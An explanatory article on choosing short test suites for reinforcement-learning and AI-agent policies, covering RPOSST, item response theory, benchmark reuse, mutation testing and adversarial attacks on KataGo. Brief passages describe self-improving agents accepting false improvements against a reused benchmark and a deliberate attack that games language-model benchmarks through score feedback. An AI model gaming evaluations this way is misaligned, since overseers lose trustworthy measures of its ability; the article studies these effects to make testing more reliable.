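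3. An adversary keeps the k pairs for which the short suite's error is largest.
4. The tester adjusts the weights to reduce the average error on those k pairs.

If k equals N, the adversary has no choice and the tester minimises the average error. With k = 1 and N = 100, the tester prepares for nearly the worst case. This caution makes sense because the next batch of policies might all resemble the one tuning policy that the short suite measures badly.

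To adjust the weights in step 4, the program keeps a running total for each test that estimates how much the error would have fallen if that test had carried all the weight. It resets negative totals to zero and sets each test's weight in proportion to its total. It does this for every combination of m tests, then returns the combination with the smallest error. A pool of 46 tests contains 1,035 pairs and 15,180 triples, so the full method works only for very short suites. The program can also add tests one at a time, which takes less computation but may give a less accurate suite.

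### Two tests out of six

In the invented table, the five policies fail 4, 3, 3, 3 and 2 of the six tests. Suppose the team wants two tests that reproduce these failure rates, and for now weights all six equally.

Tests c and d, equally weighted, do this to within 1/6. Every policy fails c and passes d, so every policy scores 1/2. That score is exactly right for P2, P3 and P4 and off by 1/6 for P1 and P5. The errors are fairly small, but these two tests can't rank the policies.

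Tests e and f do better with weights of 7/12 and 5/12.

| | P1 | P2 | P3 | P4 | P5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failure rate on all six tests | 8/12 | 6/12 | 6/12 | 6/12 | 4/12 |
| Score from c and d | 6/12 | 6/12 | 6/12 | 6/12 | 6/12 |
| Score from e and f | 7/12 | 7/12 | 5/12 | 5/12 | 5/12 |

The largest error is now 1/12, half what it was, and the scores separate P1 and P2 from the other policies. Each of the other 13 pairs of tests gives an error of at least 1/3 for some policy, whatever the weights. The weights must be unequal because each policy fails exactly one of e and f, so equal weights would give every policy a score of 1/2 again.

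The ranking from e and f is still partly wrong. It puts P2 below P3 and P4, although all three fail half the pool, and it doesn't separate P5 from P3 and P4. RPOSST minimises errors in the scores, but a small error can still put two similar policies in the wrong order.

Changing the priorities makes the task harder. If the team later decides that f matters twice as much as each other test, the failure rates become 4/7, 3/7, 4/7, 4/7 and 3/7, and the largest error with the old weights rises from 0.08 to 0.15. If the tester allows for both sets of priorities from the start, the best weights for e and f are 23/42 and 19/42, which keep the error below 0.12 under either set. These weights are somewhat less accurate than the old ones if the priorities don't change.

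Two different sets of four tests can reproduce the original rates exactly. One is a, b, e and f, with weights of 1/6, 1/6, 1/3 and 1/3. The other replaces e and f with c and d. RPOSST's criteria don't favor the first set, because they don't require a test to be solvable or to separate any policies. Both sets need a because it is the only test that distinguishes P1 from P2, even though it has the lowest difficulty score of the tests that produced both passes and failures.

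### What the guarantee covers

Morrill and colleagues prove that the weights approach the best possible ones as the number of rounds grows. The program stops after a random number of rounds between 1 and T₁. With probability (1 − p)(1 − q)(1 − α), the resulting suite's loss is then within ε/q of the smallest possible for m tests, where

ε = O(√(m/T₁) + √(log(1/p)/T₁)).

The O means "up to a constant factor". The tester can choose small values for p and q. The chance of picking the wrong combination at the end, α, shrinks exponentially with the number of final comparisons. Quadrupling T₁ halves ε. If the lists of tuning policies and priorities are finite, the program can replace the random draws with exact calculations, and the guarantee then holds with certainty.

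The theorem compares the suite with the best suite of the same length, which may also be bad. For example, any single test from the invented table is wrong by 1/2 for P2, P3 and P4, because it can only give each of them a 0 or a 1.

The theorem also concerns the tuning policies. It extends to a future policy only if the tuning policies cover it, meaning that its results are a weighted average of theirs. Its scores on the short suite and on the pool are then weighted averages of the tuning policies' scores, with the same weights, so its error can't exceed the largest of theirs.

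This condition is strict for tests with a fixed key and a pass-or-fail result. Averaging different columns of zeros and ones always produces a fraction somewhere, so a new policy meets the condition only if it fails exactly the same tests as one of the tuning policies. A sixth policy that failed only tests a, b and c would not meet it. That policy would fail half the pool, but it would rank first because it would score 0 on e and f. The condition is easier to meet when each result is an average over many runs, such as a win rate.

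Sony AI says the guarantees give confidence about policies the method has never seen. The theorem supports this only if the team has reason to think its tuning policies cover the new ones. Morrill and colleagues recommend a varied set of strong and weak tuning policies, produced in much the same way as the future candidates.

### A toy race, poker and Gran Turismo

Morrill and colleagues experimented with two-player games, so each test was a match against a particular opponent. They hid the results of 20%, 40% or 60% of the policies, used the remaining results to choose one, two or three opponents, and measured the error on the hidden policies. They repeated this with 100 random splits. They used four sets of priorities, ranging from equal weights to a strong emphasis on the hardest opponents.

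One of the simpler methods in the comparison looks for the group of tests with the smallest worst-case error under equal weights, and another adds tests one at a time. The table shows the results for two tests with 20% of the policies hidden.

| Game | Policies | RPOSST compared with simpler methods |
|---|---|---|
| Racing Arrows, leader or follower | 50 | About as good as the best group with equal weights |
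| Poker, 2012 competition | 12 | Among the best |
| Poker, 2017 competition | 15 | Clearly lower error on the hardest cases |
| Gran Turismo 7, win rate | 46 | Clearly lower error on the hardest cases |
| Gran Turismo 7, collisions penalised | 43 | All methods similar, with larger errors |

The advantage was largest in the 2017 poker data, where unequal weights mattered most. Differences between the methods were usually smaller with one or three tests, or with more policies hidden. Preparing for the worst case generally helped, since the method that minimised only the average error tended to do worse than the others. Preparing for an unfavourable policy usually helped more than preparing for unfavourable priorities.

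In Gran Turismo, RPOSST reduced 46 opponents to two. Opponent 41 wins about half its races, and opponent 16 is weaker but separates the worst policies from the rest. One opponent would not have been enough, because policy 34 won all its races against opponent 16 but only a quarter of those against opponent 41. Testing against both identified policies 1, 29 and 43 as the strongest, as did testing against all 46.

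RPOSST chose this pair in 90 of the 100 trials. Such consistency is useful in a suite that others will rely on, but in the supplementary material by Morrill and colleagues, two simpler methods were about as consistent, choosing their own most frequent pairs 92 and 87 times. The trials also overlapped considerably, since 37 of the 46 policies were visible in each and any two trials shared about 30 of them on average.

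The 46 policies were closely related, since 43 were checkpoints from a single training run and the other three came with the game. Because the splits were random, most hidden checkpoints had visible neighbours from both earlier and later in training, whereas a team building a suite today has only earlier checkpoints. The poker programs were submitted to a competition by different entrants, so they are a better check on policies from different sources, but the two sets had only 12 and 15 programs.

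In the most demanding trial, Morrill and colleagues created 500 policies for each role in Racing Arrows but let RPOSST use only 20 as tuning policies and 20 as tests, leaving 96% of the policies hidden. RPOSST was still almost always among the best methods. But a policy in this game is a single angle, so 20 tuning policies can cover the game far better than they could cover the possible behaviours of a neural network. The leader blocks the follower if their angles differ by less than π/10, and 20 policies spread over the available range are only about half that distance apart.

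Each pair of Gran Turismo policies raced 20 times, so the matrix took about 20,700 races. A new policy now needs 40 races instead of 920. The races saved exceed those used to build the matrix from the 24th new policy onward, or sooner if the team wanted the original results anyway. But a score from 40 races is noisier. For a policy that wins half its races, the standard error is about 8 percentage points, compared with 1.6 for 920 races. RPOSST treats the results in the matrix as exact and does not account for this noise, so telling two close candidates apart may take many more races against the same two opponents.

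Some of those extra runs may be avoidable. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) presents a method for comparing robot policies by checking the evidence as trials come in and stopping once the difference is clear. The method needed up to 70% fewer trials than comparisons that set the number of trials in advance, and it distinguished policies sooner when trials were scored on partial progress rather than pass or fail.

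### How examiners choose questions

Morrill and colleagues point out that educational testing has long faced the same problem. An examiner has a large bank of questions and wants a short exam that measures many students accurately. The usual tool is *item response theory*, which estimates each student's ability and each question's properties from a table of past answers. In a common version, the probability that someone with ability θ answers correctly is

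p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))).

Here b is the question's difficulty, the ability at which half the answers are correct. The *discrimination* a determines how steeply the probability rises with ability. The information that one answer provides about θ is a²p(1 − p), which is greatest at p = 1/2. The count of separated pairs, k(n − k), has the same form.

The formula can be used to estimate how much information is lost when a suite is very hard. If all tests discriminate equally well, a test from Betten and colleagues' Seaquest archive, which has a 94.8% failure rate, provides on average at most a fifth as much information as a test with a 50% failure rate.

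That loss may be temporary, because the information a test provides depends on which policies take it. *Complexity distribution of agent policies* (2013) notes that difficulty is usually estimated from earlier results on the same population, not derived from a theory of the task. Suppose policies now fail one test 90% of the time and another 50% of the time, both with a = 1. If later policies improve by 2.2 units of ability, they will fail the first test 50% of the time and the second only 10%. A test that now mainly reveals faults could therefore become useful for comparing policies.

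Discrimination can also be negative. In the invented table, the worst policy passes test f and three better ones fail it. *Analysing Results from AI Benchmarks* (2018) recommends using the discrimination parameter to spot such cases. An examiner who saw this pattern in an exam question would probably suspect bad wording and drop the question. In policy testing, f may reveal a real fault that good policies share, so dropping it would be a mistake.

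RPOSST doesn't assume that one ability explains every result, which suits games where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. It also doesn't need to treat tests as independent. According to *Enough is enough*, a post on the forum LessWrong, the information from several questions can be added together only if ability is the sole reason their results are related. The 2,500 hardest Asterix tests clearly violate this condition, because their results are nearly identical.

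### Shorter benchmarks for language-model agents

Betten and colleagues wrote in 2025 that, as far as they knew, no earlier work had used several policies to judge a test's general value. RPOSST had used several policies in 2023, but to measure how well a small set of tests represents a larger pool of tests. Much of the recent work on short test suites concerns language-model agents, which use tools to carry out tasks and can be expensive to test.

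*Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) tested a rule that needs no optimisation, which is to keep only the tasks that between 30% and 70% of earlier agents passed. This removed 44% to 70% of the tasks in seven benchmarks. The table shows how closely the ranking of new agents on each selection matched their ranking on the full benchmark, where 1 means the same order.

| Tasks kept | Agreement with full ranking |
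|---|---|
| 30% to 70% pass rate | 0.91 |
| Easiest | 0.89 |
| Spread evenly over difficulty | 0.88 |
| Chosen one at a time to predict scores | 0.84 |
| Random | 0.82 |
| Hardest | 0.64 |

The easiest tasks worked well for ranking policies because many of these benchmarks are hard, so even their easiest tasks often had middling pass rates. The hardest tasks worked poorly, which is a reason not to rank policies on a suite built to be as difficult as possible. The rule of choosing tasks with middling pass rates fails when few tasks have them, as in one benchmark where only four of 65 did.

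Ndzomga also found that predicted rankings remained accurate for new kinds of agent, but predicted scores did not. RPOSST is designed to estimate scores, so a team that only wants to know which policy is best might do better to choose tests that predict the ranking directly.

If the team does want the score, it needs representative tests as well as informative ones. In *Efficient Benchmarking in Production*, She and Lin (2026) studied 574 test runs of a data-analysis agent that its developers kept changing. They chose questions using the first half of the runs and measured the error on the second half. This is closer than a random split to how a team would use a suite. One method sorted the 519 questions by difficulty, divided them into equal groups and took one from each. With 100 questions, its error was 2.65 percentage points, against 2.94 for random questions. Choosing each question based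 on the agent's earlier answers reduced the error to 1.97. Even so, She and Lin deployed the fixed set because it was simpler to run.

Such small gains over random selection are common. *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark* (Zhang, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) found that taking a random sample of questions and using regression to predict the other results beat most of the 11 methods compared. All the methods did markedly worse on models stronger than those used to build them. This is the same coverage problem that RPOSST has, and it will recur in any project whose policies keep improving.

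Elaborate methods also need many earlier results. *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao, 2026) chooses questions that are informative about the total score but don't duplicate one another. With results from 30 models, this method beat others, but it did poorly with results from very few. In *cua-speedrun* (2026), which had eight earlier agents to learn from, a method based on item response theory was off by 8.1 percentage points, while random tasks spread over difficulty were off by 5.1. A reinforcement-learning team with a handful of policies should probably start with random tasks spread over difficulty.

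*Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) uses a surrogate model to choose each trial based on the results of earlier ones. This method typically needed at least 20% to 40% fewer trials than random testing. It measures the policy's overall performance and also searches for regions where the policy fails. But the choice of trials depends on the policy, so two policies may never face the same situations.

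A team that prunes its suite only to compare policies can lose tests it needs for safety. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) identifies 28 tasks that at least 95% of the systems in its ranking passed, and suggests replacing them because they provide little information about how the systems rank. Of these, 26 test whether an agent resists unsafe pressure or reports misconduct. A new agent that failed one of those 26 would have a serious fault that most other agents don't have, so the team should keep running them even if it leaves them out of the ranking.

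## What passing a shared suite says about a new policy

When a new policy passes nearly every test in a shared suite, we can conclude that it lacks the weaknesses common to policies for its task only if it resembles the policies used to choose the tests, the suite had no influence on its training, and the suite covers the kinds of failure that matter.

Such a result would be unusual, so it is worth checking these conditions before trusting it. Comparable policies still failed most of their runs in Breakout and Seaquest on the suites that Betten and colleagues built with 15 policies and a genetic search.

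### Policies trained in other ways

The policies that Betten and colleagues used for evaluation came from the same training script as those used to choose the tests. This fairly tests whether a suite works for another seed, but it provides no evidence about a policy with a different kind of network or a different reward.

A shared suite could make one policy look better than another that fails equally often, as the earlier example with blind spots shows. Of 10,000 states, 100 are hard for every policy, and each training script has a further 100 that its policies fail with probability 0.9. A suite built with a selection set from one script would contain both groups, 200 states in total. Another policy from that script fails about 90% of the suite, while a policy from a different script fails about 46%, because its blind spot is in other states. Over all 10,000 states, the two policies fail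 equally often.

Similarly, in Go, the vision-transformer program shared KataGo's weakness, but the adversary trained against KataGo rarely beat the transformer without further training. RPOSST's guarantee may not cover a new policy either, because Morrill and colleagues prove it only for policies whose results are weighted averages of the tuning policies' results.

To find out how far a suite generalises, researchers would have to vary the training deliberately. Combining three learning algorithms, two kinds of network and two reward functions, with ten seeds for each combination, would give 120 policies. Betten and colleagues trained more than a hundred for each game. Researchers could build a suite without the 40 policies from one algorithm, then run it on those 40 and on policies from the other two algorithms that were also left out of the selection. They would repeat this for each algorithm,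 network and reward function.

A lower failure rate in the group they left out could still mean only that the group is better at the task. Running all the policies on randomly altered starting states would show how much of the difference comes from general strength. The researchers would need to use the same oracle for every policy, and it couldn't depend on the rewards used in training. Because the suite can reveal only the weaknesses it tests for, they would also have to search the left-out group for weaknesses its members share and check whether the suite covers them.

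### Training on the tests

A team that finds failing states will naturally want to train on them. Eniser and colleagues did this in their 2025 study, using their pairs of easier and harder states. If the policy earned less from the easier state than from the harder one in every repeated run, they added the easier state to a collection of bugs. Each later training episode started from one of these bugs with probability

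p = α(1 − Δ),

where Δ is the average change in reward from one episode to the next, as a share of the largest reward. They set α to 0.5 in five of the six tasks. If rewards changed by 10% on average, 45% of episodes would start from a known bug. A bug that turned up in several rounds of testing went into the collection several times, so training returned to it more often.

Among policies with similar rewards, this training clearly reduced the number of bugs in two tasks, Lunar Lander and a highway game, and modestly reduced it in two others. Results for the last two tasks were mixed. But Eniser and colleagues counted bugs in the same pool of pairs that had supplied the training states, so the counts don't measure whether the policies also improved on similar states outside the pool. The researchers warn that a policy may overfit if a task has few bugs, and they lowered α to 0.35 for one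 such task.

KataGo shows that a policy can learn to beat known attacks and still have the underlying weakness. After its developers started a few tenths of a percent of its training games from positions based on the ring attack, it never lost to the original adversary. Tseng and colleagues then trained the adversary further, with 8% of the computation used for the defence, and it won 92% of its games with a slight variation on the old attack. In February 2024 the developers added positions from newer attacks, but another adversary won 56% of its games against the May 2024 network, again by capturing a ring.

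A team can check for this by training on some tests of a given kind and holding out others. Splitting the tests at random isn't enough, because a search that mutates its best cases produces families of near-copies, and a held-out test that nearly copies a training case is hardly new. All descendants of one starting state should go on the same side of the split.

### Choosing policies by their scores

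Even if nobody trains on the suite, developers who check it repeatedly will tend to keep changes that happen to score well on it. Suppose 50 policies would each fail 60% of an endless supply of similar tests. The luckiest policy would fail only about 49% of a suite of 100 independent tests, and about 58% of a suite of 2,500. If many of the 2,500 tests were near-copies, the luckiest policy's failure rate would fall further below 60%, as it does on a smaller suite.

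Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) give an extreme example in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*. They generated data with 10,000 random attributes and random labels, so no classifier's true accuracy could exceed 50%. They trained on half the data and kept the other half as a holdout set. A classifier built from 500 attributes that correlated with the label in both halves scored over 63% on the holdout set, because that set had also been used to choose the attributes.

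Ordinary reuse has done much less harm. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) cites a study of over a hundred Kaggle machine-learning competitions that found little evidence of severe overfitting. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert, 2026) used 36,000 trained models to compare tuning on separate data with tuning directly on the test set. Tuning on the test set inflated accuracy, but often by less than other sources of noise, and the ranking of models barely changed if every model had the same advantage. Training models on the test data itself raised accuracy to between 98.9% and 100%.

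So picking the best of a few dozen policies by their scores on a large suite is probably a minor problem, while training on the suite's tests is a serious one. But these results come mostly from classification, where the test data are a random sample. A suite of selected hard cases may be easier to overfit, because one change in behaviour can affect many of them.

The risk of accepting a false improvement is greater when a program makes and accepts its own changes. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, a 2026 paper on agents that improve themselves against a reused benchmark, found that up to 20.7% of the changes that existing methods accepted were not real improvements. The paper's stricter procedure accepted no false improvements, and its final performance was within 0.04 percentage points of the best alternatives.

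What a pass shows also depends on how much of the test results the developers see. Allouah and Duchi attacked four language-model benchmarks by submitting thousands of random combinations of models and using the feedback to build a final entry. When they could see only new records in the overall score, the final entry came first on the reused tests but not on fresh ones in 49% of trials. When they could see the per-task scores of every entry that no earlier entry had beaten on every task, this happened in 95% of trials. They leave open how often normal development has this problem, but a list of exactly which tests a policy failed reveals even more than per-task scores.

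Renggli, Karlaš and colleagues (2019), in *Continuous Integration of Machine Learning Models with ease.ml/ci*, turn this concern into a budget. Developers using their system learn only whether each new model passed, and the team must supply new tests after a fixed number of uses. After H answers there are 2ᴴ possible histories of passes and failures, and the estimate has to be reliable for all of them. The number of tests required is

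n = (H ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) ÷ (2ε²),

where ε is the acceptable error and δ is the chance of exceeding it. With 2,500 independent tests, an error of five percentage points and 95% confidence, a team could reveal 13 results. If the developers see none of the results, H ln 2 becomes ln H, and the same tests can serve for more than 13,000 policies. These figures guard against the worst case and assume randomly drawn tests, so they are only a rough guide for a selected suite.

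### Deliberately faulty agents

Checking whether a suite covers the failures that matter is hard because nobody has a complete list of them. Mutation testing provides a partial check. In ordinary software, the tester puts small deliberate faults into a program and counts how many the tests detect. Each faulty version is called a *mutant*, a test that detects it is said to *kill* it, and the share of mutants killed is the *mutation score*.

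Thomas, Biagiola and colleagues (2024), in *μPRL*, adapted mutation testing to reinforcement learning. To make the faults realistic, they examined 2,787 posts and code changes from programming forums and GitHub, and derived 15 kinds of mutation from the mistakes they found. Their tool implements eight of them, including stopping training early and changing how much the agent values later rewards.

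A single faulty agent might do badly only because of its seed, so Thomas and colleagues trained ten normal agents and ten faulty ones, called mutants, on the same ten seeds. Each pair then ran the tests, and Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts, determined whether the mutant failed significantly more often. If the normal agent failed 2 of 50 tests, for example, the mutant had to fail at least 10. They left out mutants that they couldn't distinguish from normal agents even on the training situations, as well as mutants so bad that almost any test would detect them.

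They then checked whether mutation scores separate good tests from bad ones. Their weak generator drew 200 random situations and kept the 50 that the normal agent handled most comfortably. Their strong generator trained a failure predictor for each mutant and used it to choose 100 situations, each the riskiest of 500 random ones. Sensitivity is the difference between the two mutation scores divided by the strong generator's score. The table shows the results for four learning algorithms, averaged over the kinds of mutation.

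| Task and algorithm | Killed by weak tests | Killed by strong tests | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart Pole, DQN | 66% | 71% | 0.11 |
| Cart Pole, PPO | 45% | 55% | 0.18 |
| Lunar Lander, DQN | 31% | 77% | 0.60 |
| Lunar Lander, PPO | 8% | 73% | 0.90 |
| Parking, SAC | 20% | 95% | 0.80 |
| Parking, TQC | 3% | 53% | 0.96 |
| Humanoid, SAC | 0% | 17% | 1.00 |
| Humanoid, TQC | 5% | 10% | 0.50 |

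Outside Cart Pole, the score clearly separates the two generators. An earlier tool, RLMutation, had a sensitivity of at most 0.04 because even the weak tests killed more than 80% of its mutants. But sensitivity can be high even when the strong tests kill few mutants. For the humanoid trained with SAC, sensitivity was 1.00, although the strong tests killed only 17%.

The strong generator also has an advantage over a shared suite because it learns from the mutant it is meant to expose. These scores therefore show what tailored tests can detect. The same procedure would work with a fixed suite, but Betten and colleagues measured only the difficulty and variety of their suite.

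A very hard suite might do badly on this measure. If a normal policy already fails 47 of 50 tests, a mutant that fails all 50 is not worse by a statistically significant margin. Adding tests would help, but a mutant may also fail in easy situations that the suite leaves out. In the invented table, every policy passes test d, so a suite of difficult tests would exclude it. Test d could still show that a new policy had lost a basic skill, which is a good reason to keep a separate set of easy tests.

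*Mutation Testing for Multi-Agent Workflows* (2026) cites evidence from ordinary software that mutation scores are a useful guide to how well tests find real faults. Its experiments on systems of several AI agents showed that tests can exercise most parts of a system and still have a low mutation score. So the variety of observations in Betten and colleagues' archive doesn't guarantee that it would detect faults. A high mutation score would also be limited evidence, because the mutants in μPRL imitate mistakes in setting up training, while KataGo's weakness appeared even though its training had gone as planned.

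### Pass rates and failure rates

A policy's failure rate on selected hard cases differs from its failure rate in use. In the original example of 10,000 states, suppose the suite consists of the 100 hard ones. A policy that fails 90 of them and 297 others fails 3.9% of all states. If retraining cuts its failure rate on the suite from 90% to 10% and changes nothing else, the overall rate falls only to 3.1%. Importance sampling could correct for this if the team knew how likely each state was to be selected, but an archive that keeps the hardest test in each cell doesn't provide those probabilities.

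Unlike passing a shared suite of the same size, passing n random tests puts an upper bound on a policy's failure rate. A policy that fails with probability p in each independent episode passes n in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n, so if the policy passes all n random tests, the team can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3/n. For 2,500 random tests, the bound is about 0.12%.

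The random tests must match the conditions of use, and the team has to choose the policy before running them. Suppose 50 candidate policies each fail 0.15% of episodes. Each has a 2% chance of passing 2,500 tests in a row, but the chance that at least one does is about 70%. A team that tested all 50 and released one that passed would wrongly conclude that the policy's failure rate was below 0.12%. Allowing for all 50 candidates raises the bound to 0.28%.

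### The case for searching against one policy

A company that releases a policy is responsible for all its failures, whether or not other policies share them. In the example, 297 of P1's 387 failures, more than three-quarters, are in states that are not hard, so even a suite of all the hard states would miss them. Random testing would find some of them, but if failures are rare, only a search that runs P1 itself is likely to find many in a reasonable time.

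Fixed tests are also least useful for policies that have learned to pass them. Uesato and colleagues' humanoid policy no longer fell from any of the old poses, but their search still found ways to make it fall. Tseng and colleagues found a different kind of weakness in KataGo by training a new adversary. It got the December 2023 network to give away two stones for no benefit, in a position where a rule against repeating earlier positions then prevented KataGo from recapturing. The adversary won 91% of its games against KataGo at a superhuman setting, though it did worse when KataGo searched more deeply. No collection of ring positions would have revealed this weakness. If other people might look for a policy's failures after its release, the team should look for them before releasing it.

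Betten and colleagues accept that tailored tests make sense when the only aim is to validate one policy. They argue that using shared tests early in development reduces the work of final testing. This is plausible, but they didn't compare projects with and without a shared suite, so any saving is still a prediction. Each failure might even take longer to find in the final search, because the common ones would already be gone.

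During development, a shared suite lets a team compare many policies on the same situations and notice weaknesses that persist across seeds and settings. Before release, failures unique to the chosen policy matter just as much as shared ones. If the team has to choose between the shared suite and a search tailored to that policy at that point, it should choose the search and also run enough random tests to bound the failure rate.

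### Running both

The methods above suggest five sets of tests, which differ in how much the developers should see.

| Tests | When to run them | What developers see |
|---|---|---|
| Open shared tests | Throughout development | Every result |
| Hidden shared tests | A fixed number of times | Overall pass or fail |
| Easy tests | After every change | Every result |
| Tailored search | Before release | Every failure |
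| Random tests | Once, on the chosen policy | Number of failures |

The policies used to select the tests should cover the algorithms, networks and rewards that the team might use next. The team can leave one group of policies out of the selection and then run the suite on that group, which gives an early warning if the tests work for only one kind of policy. A change of training method is a reason to select the tests again.

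For the hidden tests, the team can copy the arrangement of Renggli and colleagues, in which a team sends results to an address that the developers can't read. When the hidden tests reach their limit, the team gives them to the developers as open tests and builds new ones. A small batch of fresh tests can show whether the limit was too generous. If recent policies do much better on the hidden tests than on fresh ones of the same kind, the hidden tests have probably influenced development and need replacing early.

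Test results also go out of date. In the *DreamTest* experiments, between 2% and 10% of the outcomes logged during training no longer held for the finished policy, so a team should rerun the tests on each new version of the policy. If the simulator or the oracle changes, the team also has to recheck that each test is solvable, because a recorded solution may no longer work.

A test that every recent policy passes can move to the easy set, where it will still catch a later version that loses the skill. Failures from the tailored search can become candidates for the next shared suite, and the selection set will show which of these failures other policies share.
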